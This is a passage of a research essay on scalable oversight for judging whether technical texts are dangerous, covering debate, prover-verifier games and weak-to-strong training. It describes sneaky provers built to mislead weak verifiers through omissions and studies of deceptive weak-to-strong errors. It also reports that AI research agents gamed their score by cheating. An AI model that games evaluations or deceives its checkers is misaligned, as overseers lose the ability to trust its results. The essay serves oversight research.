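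Bowman and colleagues turned this into a cycle, in which the researchers revise the method after each round of expert grading and try again. In their first experiment, laypeople answered 57.2% of specialised exam questions correctly by themselves and 75.4% with a chatbot's help. The best result for the model alone was 65.6%, and they took 90% as an estimate for experts. The chatbot's help therefore closed 55% of the gap between laypeople and experts:

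*(75.4 − 57.2) ÷ (90 − 57.2) = 0.55*

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) tests oversight methods on software projects and also judges them by how close non-experts come to expert supervision.

Bowman and colleagues didn't retrain their model, and a test about danger wouldn't have to either, but experts would have to replace the answer key. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which a contractor never learns. In a second task, they made participants weaker judges by giving them only five minutes to read a long story. That method is convenient, but the contractor could study the velorin page all week and still not know whether step five works.

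One commenter on Cotra's article doubted that sandwiching has a general solution. The commenter gave the example of a business owner who knows nothing about contracts and has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, a problem people have struggled with for centuries. The commenter expected an owner with legal training to get a much better contract. This is a good reason to include experts as a comparison group, and to expect a method to close only part of the gap between non-experts and experts.

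### A harmless stand-in for velorin

No published study appears to have combined expert labels, lay judges, stronger debaters and a verdict on what a technical text would enable someone to do. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

A test of debate could use instructions for making crystalline pottery glazes instead of poisons. These glazes grow visible crystals while the kiln cools, and beginners usually fail at them because small errors in temperature spoil the result. The judge would read a page of instructions and decide whether it would raise a beginner's chance of making the glaze by at least ten percentage points over a standard handbook. This requires most of the judgments needed to decide whether a text is dangerous, including whether the procedure works, what it adds, who is reading and where the threshold lies. It leaves out severity, because a failed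 glaze injures nobody.

The researchers would write pages that differ in whether they work or have two steps swapped, whether they repeat the handbook or supply something it lacks, and whether they promise astonishing results or read like a supplier's data sheet. The correct answer would be "yes" only for pages that work and add something. These should make up half the set, so that a judge who always gives the same answer scores 50%. Exciting and dull pages should be equally common among the "yes" and "no" pages, so that judging by tone gives no advantage.

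Specialist potters would label the pages independently, without seeing any debate, and the researchers would report how well they agreed. Experts may misjudge what beginners can do, as the virologists did, so groups of beginners should also try some of the pages. This is practical if the researchers pick pages with large effects, since just over 30 beginners in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 40%.

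Before the main experiment, the debater model, the laypeople and the potters should each label a trial set alone. The design works only if the model does better than the laypeople and worse than the potters. Bowman and colleagues had to drop one participant from each task who did far better unaided than the rest. A keen amateur potter among the laypeople would cause the same problem.

### Comparison groups

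All the lay judges would get the page, the written rule, the handbook and the same amount of time. Only the help would differ.

| Who judges | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| Laypeople without help | The starting point |
| Laypeople with one adviser that chooses its own answer | Shows whether an opponent adds anything to asking one chatbot |
| Laypeople with one adviser told which answer to defend, wrong half the time | Shows how far one-sided argument moves verdicts |
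| Laypeople with a single message from a critic | Shows whether later rounds are worth having |
| Laypeople with a two-round debate | The method under test |
| The debater model alone | Shows whether the human judge adds anything |
| Potters who did not write the labels | The expert level |

The same model should play every adviser, critic and debater. No potter should help write its instructions or correct its arguments, because that would give the model expert help. The written rule can state the threshold, as a real policy would, but shouldn't explain how glazes work.

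The groups would have to be larger than in most human studies of debate. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75% requires about 330 independent judgments per group, more than three times the size of the October study's basic debate group. Each person could judge several pages, but one person's answers would be correlated, so the study would need more judgments in total.

### What would count as success

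Suppose laypeople judge 60% of pages correctly without help, 66% with an adviser that chooses its own answer, and 78% after a debate, while potters judge 90% correctly. Debate has then closed 18 points of the 30-point gap between laypeople and potters, or 60%. A reasonable standard, set before the test, would require debate to close at least half the gap and clearly beat the adviser.

Average accuracy could still hide a failure, so debate should also improve verdicts on pages with misleading appearances, such as dull pages that help and exciting ones that don't. It should reduce the number of helpful pages that judges pass as useless, because CourtGuard's debates matched a single judge's average accuracy but missed more harmful responses. The gain should also hold on the pages that beginners tried, where the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

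The pottery test should score judges separately on the pages that the debater model gets wrong, because judges who follow the model would score well on average, as the judges in Jiang and colleagues' cooperative experiment did. If the laypeople are right on some of the pages where the model alone is wrong, the debate has helped them judge the arguments. If they are wrong on nearly all of those pages, a developer could save money by asking only the model.

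Judges' confidence might help decide which pages still need an expert. In the October study, accuracy was 61% over all judgments and 75% among those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. When the combined vote of Bowman and colleagues' participants showed the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong on 19% of exam questions. The pottery test should therefore report how often judges are sure that a helpful page is useless, because those pages would never reach an expert.

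A failure in this test would be more informative than a success. The debaters could name any temperature or missing step, the judges could look things up, and the researchers could fire a kiln to see who was right. Developers might have to restrict all three when a page is about a real poison, so if laypeople still couldn't judge the pages in this test, there would be little reason to expect a contractor to do better with that page.

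## Prover-verifier games and checkable arguments about danger

In a debate, the contractor has to work with whatever arguments the debaters write. A prover-verifier game instead trains a model to write arguments that a weak reader can check. The method worked fairly well on school mathematics in 2024. Using it to judge danger would require labels that hardly exist, and might teach a model to explain hazardous procedures to beginners.

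### How the game works

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced prover-verifier games, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier of an answer, whether or not it is true. The paper proves that the game does not work if the prover commits to a strategy first. If the verifier commits first, the prover can search the verifier's strategy for weaknesses, so the verifier does well only if it is hard to fool.

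Kirchner and colleagues turned this into a training method for models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiments, training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover. A single model played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, following different instructions for each role. In every round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the starting model and all earlier provers, then trained the prover to earn high scores from that verifier. The next verifier's training data included wrong solutions that had fooled the previous one.

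An example in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover improved. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A later one did its arithmetic correctly but gave Shawna's age as 15 instead of 9, which made her father 75.

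The reward depended on the prover's role and on *v′*, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

*reward = v′, if the solution fits the role and v′ is above 0*

*reward = −v′, if the solution does not fit the role and v′ is above 0*

*reward = −1, if v′ is 0 or less*

If a correct solution scores 1.2 above average, the helpful prover gets a reward of 1.2 and the sneaky prover gets −1.2. The helpful prover gets −1 for a correct solution that scores below average, so its solutions have to be convincing as well as correct.

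The goal is *checkability*, which Kirchner and colleagues define by two conditions. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always gives a right solution and the verifier always accepts it. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. If *v* is the verifier's score between 0 and 1, *x* a problem and *h(x)* the helpful prover's solution, the conditions are:

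*completeness: for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1*

*soundness: for every x and every wrong solution z from such a prover, v(x, z) = 0*

Real models can only approximate this. The researchers tested soundness by training new sneaky provers against finished verifiers and measuring how long each prover took to find a convincing wrong solution. The provers generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds.

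### Results with hurried human checkers

To see whether people also found the solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors got no feedback on whether their judgments were correct.

Training a prover only to get right answers made it accurate but hard to follow. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were mostly unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. By the end of the prover-verifier game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

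The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the prover trained solely for correct answers. This shortfall is a *legibility tax*, the accuracy lost by keeping a model's answers easy to check.

In a pilot, ten checkers also seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to judge as training went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed.

The method was sensitive to the difference in size between the prover and the verifier. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced provers that wrote poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that too weak a verifier cannot check solutions at all. The contractor may also lack the ability to check them.

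### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite its solution for the reader. In February, Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for accuracy, then left it unchanged while they trained two translators. The "faithful" translator learned to present the solver's answer convincingly, and the "sneaky" translator, which was given the right answer, learned to argue for a wrong one. When the solver was wrong, the faithful translator lost reward for making the mistake sound convincing.

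| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. However, Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations, and reported only that the text generally became shorter and more structured. The ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The models were old and small, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and 1.5 billion for the verifier.

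In the velorin case, the solver would be a strong model that uses all its chemistry knowledge to decide whether the page is dangerous, and the translator would rewrite its reasoning for the contractor. Faithfulness would mean much less here than in mathematics, because Kim and Lee check only whether the final answers match. A translator could keep the verdict "dangerous" but support it with an argument the solver never used.

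### Claims and sneaky proofs about danger

A helpful prover would argue for the true verdict and a sneaky one for the false verdict, so each might have to argue for either "dangerous" or "harmless":

| | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| The page is dangerous | Shows that the recipe works and that readers cannot get it elsewhere | Calls it harmless, shows that six routes to harm fail, and leaves out a seventh that works |
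| The page is harmless | Produces a library book with the same recipe | Calls it dangerous, shows that the recipe works, and leaves out the book |

The sneaky proofs in this table contain only true statements and mislead by omission. The contractor could check every sentence of a sneaky proof about velorin and still reach the wrong verdict. In school mathematics, a wrong answer normally comes from a mistake in the solution that a careful reader can find. Omissions are especially hard to prevent when the claim is "harmless", since that claim covers every route.

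A developer could let provers argue only that a page is dangerous, and approve any page that no prover shows to be dangerous. Then nobody would have to prove harmlessness, but a dangerous page would be approved whenever no prover could explain the danger well enough.

Breaking a warning into small steps makes each step easier to check but gives the contractor more chances to make a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses reviews that reject a claim as soon as one check fails. If the contractor had a 95% chance of judging each of nine true steps correctly, regardless of what happened at earlier steps, a true warning would survive 63% of the time (0.95⁹), and the contractor would pass the dangerous page the other 37% of the time.

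### Where the labels would come from

Training a prover-verifier game requires a label for every solution, saying whether it is correct. In school mathematics, checking the final answer is enough to assign that label, because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. A verdict on danger has only two possible answers, so a bad argument can easily reach the right one. If a prover argued that the velorin page is dangerous because the solvent smells unpleasant, its solution would still be labelled correct.

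Someone would therefore have to label the arguments as well as the verdicts. *ProofVerifier* (2026) does this for mathematical proofs, where there may be no final answer to compare. Models help produce the labels, people audit them, and the verifiers were trained on more than 18,000 examples. For arguments about danger, the auditors would have to be experts in the relevant science who could also spot an omission.

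Kim and Lee used about 16,000 problems. If an expert needed ten minutes per page, labelling 16,000 pages would take about 2,700 hours, not including time spent on the arguments. Trials with beginners would take far longer. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended all 39 four-hour sessions.

Labeling mistakes would do particular harm in this game. If the experts wrongly label a dangerous page "harmless", a prover that correctly explains the danger counts as sneaky. Each time it convinces the verifier, the developer adds its argument to the next round's examples of what to reject, so the verifier would learn to distrust true warnings of that kind. This is an inference from how the training works, since the published experiments used problems with known answers.

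The verifier might also learn to recognise a style instead of checking arguments. In the early rounds of Kirchner and colleagues' game, a very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly, probably from superficial features. By the last round, its accuracy was close to chance. Under a different reward, the provers' solutions stayed easy to tell apart throughout. If the provers in a game about danger wrote alarming warnings and calm reassurances, a verifier could score well by judging the tone, unless the examples included plenty of false alarms and dangerous pages written in a dull style.

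Kirchner and colleagues suggest two ways to train without labels for every problem. One is to train on many subjects with known answers and hope that the prover also writes checkable arguments on other subjects. They did not test this, and even if it worked, the verifier might not learn anything about baselines or beginners. The other is to use signals such as how convincing an argument is. When they rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, human checkers became no more accurate over the rounds, although that comparison also came from the flawed pilot.

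A label also requires a question with a definite answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* excludes statements without a definite answer, and "this page is dangerous" is one of these until someone specifies the readers, the baseline and the threshold. Experts could then at least disagree about the same claim.

### How legibility may add uplift

Even with perfect labels, the training could have a harmful side effect. The argument has four premises:

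1. To prove that a page is dangerous, a prover usually has to show that its procedure works and that it supplies something readers lack.
2. The game rewards arguments that a weak reader can check, which encourages the prover to spell out steps that an expert would skip.
3. If a hurried layperson can check each step of an argument that a procedure works, a novice who reads the argument can probably follow the procedure more easily.
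4. Some people who want to cause harm know no more about the subject than the layperson does.

Training a prover to write legible proofs of danger therefore probably also trains it to write texts that provide more uplift. This is an inference, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

OpenAI's example about Shawna's father illustrates the second premise. The starting model gave Shawna's age and her father's in two short lines. After five rounds of training, the prover started with Aliya's age and explained each multiplication in turn. Such detail is harmless and helpful in mathematics, but an equally detailed explanation of velorin would help a beginner as much as it would help the contractor.

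If a translator worked, it would make the problem worse by turning an expert's reasoning into something a layperson could use. Proofs of harmlessness can have the same effect. If a prover shows that the second velorin page fails because steps four and seven are in the wrong order, anyone who reads the proof learns how to fix the recipe.

The third premise is the weakest, because following an argument is different from carrying out a procedure. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave weak models increasingly long portions of reasoning from 12 models and measured how often the weak models then reached the right answer, which they call *transfer utility*. They also had weak models judge whether complete pieces of reasoning were correct.

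In competition mathematics, models whose reasoning did well on one measure tended to do well on the other. When the researchers inserted errors, transfer utility had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a weak checker's F1 score. This fits the third premise, since reasoning that helped a weak reader finish the work was also easier for that reader to check.

The relationship disappeared on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Transfer utility correlated at 0.77 with the share of the checker's error reports that were right, but this fell to −0.09 after the researchers accounted for reasoning length. Roytburg and colleagues think the weak models lacked the facts they needed to check the science.

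This result weakens the case that checkable arguments about chemistry must also be useful to beginners. It doesn't show that arguments can safely be made checkable without helping beginners, because the checkers did poorly on science in general and may have been able to check few arguments. Training a prover for legibility would reward it for supplying the missing facts, which might make checkable arguments useful to beginners again. The result is also consistent with a worse outcome for the contractor, in which a text helps a beginner but a layperson can't check it.

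Training can make a model's reasoning more useful to a weaker reader. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning partway through and rewarded the model if a smaller one could finish the problem correctly. In their main experiment, the smaller model's success counted ten times as much as the larger model's own correct answer. As training went on, the smaller model completed more problems, and its advantage over the result from ordinary training generally grew. Lee and colleagues rewarded usefulness directly, so their result does not show that rewarding checkability has the same effect.

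That would be easy to test on harmless problems. Researchers could take the helpful prover's solutions from each round of a prover-verifier game, give a weak model the first half of each, and count how many it completed. If the number rose from round to round while the solutions' accuracy and length stayed about the same, the training would be making the solutions more useful as well as more legible.

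The need for hands-on work limits how much any text can help. Even so, in Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with language models could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and they succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average than those without models. Text can help more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices using models outscored experts using only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

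A legible proof is therefore most likely to help someone held back by a missing fact or a bad plan, such as a trained chemist who lacks only the right drying time for velorin.

### Proofs that show results and leave out the method

The first premise also has exceptions, because a proof can be clear about what a procedure does without explaining how. As a harmless example, suppose a prover has to show that a page would help beginners make a crystalline pottery glaze.

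The prover could explain the method, for example by pointing out that the standard handbook omits how long the kiln must stay hot for crystals to grow, while the page gives three hours. A layperson can check this by comparing the page with the handbook, but will then know the missing detail.

Alternatively, the prover could point to finished pots. Suppose ten beginners followed the page and ten followed the handbook. The prover claims that all ten pots made with the page have crystals and none of the others do. A layperson can check this by looking at the pots, without learning anything about how to run the kiln.

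*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows both kinds of evidence, since a user may check a claim's consequences or the reasoning behind it. For a check to count, it must have a known chance of exposing a false claim. The judge could pick three of the ten pots made with the page at random. If four of the ten had no crystals, the judge would find at least one of them five times in six:

*1 − (6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8) = 5/6*

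Legibility doesn't always add uplift. But somebody had to fire the pots to produce the evidence, and producing the same evidence about velorin would mean making a poison. A sneaky prover could also invent a trial, and a verifier that reads only text couldn't inspect any pots. Telling the contractor how many people velorin would injure reveals no method, but it doesn't show that what the page describes would work.

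The training would also have to favour this kind of proof. The reward in Kirchner and colleagues' game has no term for what a reader learns. If the verifier finds it easier to check a calculation than a report of a trial, the prover will earn more by explaining the method. A developer could subtract a penalty for uplift, estimated by giving a weak model the same kind of argument about a harmless procedure and measuring how much its success rate rises:

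*reward = how convincing the argument is − λ × the estimated uplift*

Suppose an explanation of the method scores 0.9 for convincing the verifier and raises the weak model's success by 0.5, while a report of results scores 0.7 and raises it by 0.1. With λ = 1, the reward is 0.4 for the explanation and 0.6 for the report, so the prover learns to write reports. With λ = 0.2, the rewards are 0.80 and 0.68, so it learns to write explanations. If λ is very high, the prover does best by just asserting that the page is dangerous, and the contractor again has nothing to check.

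## Learning to recognise danger from weak labels

A weak judge has to follow an argument in debate and prover-verifier games, but only has to provide labels in weak-to-strong training. The contractor marks a few thousand pages "dangerous" or "harmless" without help, and the developer trains a much stronger model on those labels. The developer hopes the stronger model will be right about many of the pages the contractor got wrong, and can then do the judging.

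### How the training works

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested the idea by putting a small model (the teacher) in the contractor's place and training a larger model (the student) on its labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is how much of the gap between the teacher's score and a ceiling the student closes. The ceiling is the score the same large model gets when trained on correct labels. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 (or 100%) if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher.

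GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which mixes the teacher's label with the student's own current verdict:

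*training target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's verdict*

Suppose the teacher gives a page a 20% chance of being dangerous, and α is 0.5. If the student predicts "dangerous", its verdict counts as 1 and the target is 0.6, so training no longer pushes it towards "harmless". If the student predicts "harmless", its verdict counts as 0 and the target is 0.1. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this change raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

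The improvement is not reliable. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated this kind of experiment with several variants and found only possible signs that the confidence loss helps consistently. Burns and colleagues found that confidence losses worked badly when one label was much more common than the other. This could be a problem for judging danger because harmful text is usually rare. Only 3.66% of the 41,944 exchanges in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have been right 96% of the time.

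### Studies that used safety labels

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) was an early test of the method directly on safety. It used very small models, with GPT-2 small teaching GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters) to spot unsafe requests. The teacher scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, so the student recovered 18% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. When several teachers voted on each label, the teacher and student scores both rose slightly, but the recovery fell to 17% because the teachers gained more than the student.

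Requests in this test were labelled by their source. The unsafe ones came from two collections of harmful prompts, and ChatGPT wrote safe ones to fill out the set, so a model could have identified some of the safe requests by ChatGPT's style. The labels also applied to requests, and a request's label is a poor guide to whether the answer is dangerous. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness*, prompt labels and response labels agreed only weakly. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models tested, only 18 drew one from all seven.

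In a second test by Ye and colleagues, the models continued a piece of text and an automated tool scored the result for toxicity. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the teacher, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. The paper reports that the student recovered 0.373 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model, but its own formula gives 0.63, and 0.373 is the share of the gap that remained.

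Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used pairs of replies labelled by which was less harmful. Their models came from the GPT-2 family and from Pythia, with the Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Better teachers produced better students. They also proved a limit on how far a student can move from its teacher:

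*teacher's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√D*

*D* measures how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's, and *C* is a constant. Training on the teacher's labels makes *D* smaller, which reduces how much the student can improve on the teacher. A student that matched the contractor perfectly would repeat all the contractor's mistakes.

A developer usually wants a model to be helpful as well as harmless, and the two goals can conflict. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, trained students on a weak teacher's harmlessness labels, with and without a second goal that pulled the other way. They then looked at which verdicts the second goal had spoiled:

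*deception score = spoiled verdicts that only the strong model could have got right ÷ all spoiled verdicts*

A model counted as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer with at least 75% confidence. If the second goal spoiled 40 verdicts, and the strong model knew the answer but the weak model did not in 12 of them, the score would be 30%.

Such errors appeared in almost all their experiments, with models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B, and became more common as the gap between teacher and student grew. Having the teacher train a medium-sized model, which then trained the large one, helped a little. "Deception" is a strong word for these errors, because the score doesn't measure intent. The teacher's labels carry little information about cases it doesn't understand, so a competing goal may simply have more influence on the student in those cases. The result would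 still be bad for the contractor, because if helpfulness training made a model approve dangerous chemistry more often, the new mistakes could be on the pages the contractor cannot check.

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, trained four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on preferences from automated judges. They report a 12.41% improvement in safety, with up to 11 times less training data than a comparison method that used human labels. But the judges had 8 billion and 13 billion parameters, so they were larger than the models they trained, the reverse of the contractor's situation. Another automated judge scored the results, and it might share the first judges' blind spots.

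The labels in these studies covered matters such as rude text, unsafe requests and which of two replies was less harmful. None of the studies used expert judgments of technical hazard. Apart from some of the models in Yang and colleagues' study, the student models were tiny by current standards. The results show that weak safety labels can train a somewhat better judge of ordinary harmful content. They do not show that such labels can train a model to judge whether a drying time makes velorin possible.

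### Better results without safety labels

Later work has recovered more of the gap by choosing which weak labels to use. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a strong model to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. If it probably could, the student learned from its own answer instead of the teacher's. With GPT-2 teaching Qwen-14B, recovery rose from 46% to 65% on science questions, but only from 4% to 15% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On the reading questions, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its teacher.

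Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity which of the teacher's labels were correct. They then trained the student only on the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. The table shows the average accuracy on five sets of knowledge questions, with Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher and Qwen3-14B as the student.

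| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 79.4% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% |
| Student trained on trusted weak labels | 87.1% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 87.0% |

The trusted labels worked as well as correct ones. The table also reveals a weakness of PGR, because the untrained student already closes 78% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling:

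*(79.4 − 52.6) ÷ (87.0 − 52.6) = 0.78*

Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the untrained student's score as the baseline for measuring recovery. A developer who trains a strong model on the contractor's labels should likewise compare it with the same model before training. If the untrained model judges the velorin page almost as well, the contractor's labels have added little.

AI agents have also nearly closed the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), two human researchers spent seven days adapting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on chat data. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The agents were frontier models, but they trained small ones, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion. Anthropic also reported that the agents found unexpected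 ways to raise their score by cheating. The gain disappeared in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

*DC-W2S* (2026) comes closer to the contractor's subject. It selects the most useful examples from unreliably labelled data and trains a model to judge the steps of an argument in biology. The model judges whether the reasoning is correct, not whether the content is dangerous. No published study appears to have tested weak-to-strong training on a frontier model using experts' labels of technical hazard.

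### What the student already knows

The method assumes that the student already represents the property the labels describe, that the teacher's errors are hard to imitate, and that the score measures what matters.

The first premise is plausible for the chemistry. A strong model was trained on a great deal of chemistry and may well be able to recognise that following the page with swapped steps would produce brown water. The contractor's labels would then only have to draw out that ability.

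It is less plausible for the baseline. Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic because their models had probably seen similar questions, with answers, in their original training data. Few texts record whether a page of chemistry helped a beginner. If experts tend to overestimate beginners, as the virologists did, a model trained on their writing may do the same.

The threshold is harder still, because a model's existing knowledge cannot include how much added harm a particular company will accept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows this problem in a harmless test. The paper's method trains a model on labels it generates itself, with none from people. The researchers decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than guessing, because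 nothing it had learned about good poetry favoured poems that mention the sun.

Even if a developer writes the threshold into the instructions, the model may judge by something more noticeable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that use either no labels or only labels for easy examples. When the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, almost all the methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most produced labels that followed the speaker's political side. These methods differ from weak-to-strong training, but both depend on the model picking out the intended property. A student trained to recognise danger might instead learn to detect alarming language, which is easy to notice and often accompanies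 danger.

### Errors that are easy to copy

Two teachers with the same accuracy can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues showed this by making the same number of correct labels wrong in different ways. When they changed labels at random, the student could not predict the mistakes and was often much more accurate than its labels. When they changed the labels of the longest examples, the student soon learned to make the same mistakes.

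They also made imitation trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to the question. Average recovery fell from around 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%. The confidence loss raised it only to about 5%, compared with around 80% when that loss was used on the original tasks.

A contractor who judges by tone makes mistakes that a language model can learn to copy from a few examples, because "flag anything that sounds alarming" is about as simple a rule as "get the longest ones wrong". Consistency doesn't make such labels more accurate. In another test in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, five annotators guessed whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

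The best evidence against this worry is that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. But those mistakes came from small models, and Burns and colleagues pointed out that future models may be much better at imitating people. Training on human writing exposes a model to many examples of people reacting to how a text sounds.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of which errors survive. They study simple students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. In the main case, measured by squared error:

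*student's error = lowest error the student could reach + the part of the teacher's error it can represent*

The student filters out the teacher errors that it can't represent. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average error of 5, yet the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. Large language models are more complicated, but the theory suggests that a strong model may inherit a teacher's bias towards tone in full, because it can represent alarming tone very well.

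Existing safety classifiers share a weakness of this sort. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter teacher found only about 14% of the harmful advice in a benchmark, and that a 4-million-parameter network did about as badly. The models mostly labelled the advice safe because it did not read as harmful by itself. The paper attributes the failures to the definition of the category, since models of very different sizes and designs all failed on it. If so, the developer would have to write a better definition, because a stronger student would not solve the problem. A classifier would similarly miss the supplier's data sheet because nothing in it reads as harmful.

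Adding more examples of dull hazards can make things worse if the same teacher labels them. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied this with images, such as birds that usually appear against a typical background. A teacher that had rarely seen birds against an unusual background still helped its student when the student's images were equally unbalanced. The student gained less as the researchers balanced its images, because more of them were then of the kind the teacher labelled poorly.

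Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. It also helped with the unusual images, even though the selection tended to discard many of them when the teacher had learned from unbalanced data. It is unknown whether dull hazards would benefit similarly.

### A student that finds no hidden hazards

A high PGR can hide a complete failure on the texts that matter most. In an invented set of 1,000 texts, 500 look alarming, and 200 of these are hazardous. The other 500 look plain, and 100 of these are hazardous. The teacher flags every alarming text and passes every plain one. It correctly labels the 200 hazardous texts that look alarming and the 400 harmless texts that look plain, so its accuracy is 60%.

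Student A learns to clear 150 of the teacher's 300 false alarms and changes nothing else, which raises its score to 75%. If the same model trained on correct labels would score 95%, student A has recovered 43% of the gap:

*(75 − 60) ÷ (95 − 60) = 0.43*

That is a respectable result by the standards of the 2023 experiments, but student A still passes all 100 plain hazards as safe. Student B gets the same score by clearing only 50 false alarms but finding every plain hazard.

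| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming hazards found, out of 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Plain hazards found, out of 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms | 300 | 150 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| PGR | 0% | 43% | 43% |

If missing a hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm, student A's mistakes add up to 1,150 points and student B's to 250. A student could correct all 300 false alarms, find none of the plain hazards, and still recover 86% of the gap.

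Keeping only the teacher's correct labels would not solve this. The 600 correct labels cover the 200 alarming hazards and the 400 plain harmless texts, so tone predicts danger perfectly in that training set. A student trained on it could still learn the teacher's rule. This example suggests that a filter like Uzunoğlu and colleagues' could work much less well for danger than it did for knowledge questions. Their filter also uses a model's internal activity, which a human contractor cannot supply.

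### Using a few expert labels

A developer could detect student A's failure by having experts label some of the plain texts. A random sample of 100 would contain about 20 hazards. If the student flagged none of those 20, the developer could be 95% confident that it finds fewer than 14% of plain hazards. In practice the experts would have to read more. If only 3.66% of plain texts were hazardous, they would need to read about 550 to find 20 hazards.

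Expert labels can also help a developer choose between teachers, such as a contractor, a small model and a list of forbidden words. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled text cannot always show which teacher to trust. Adding correct labels can settle the choice, and in their theory the number needed depends on how the teachers differ, not on how complex the student is. This is encouraging for chemistry, where expert time is scarce and student models are very large. But because the labels must be correct, they would not reveal a mistake that the experts themselves make about beginners.

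### Training without written explanations

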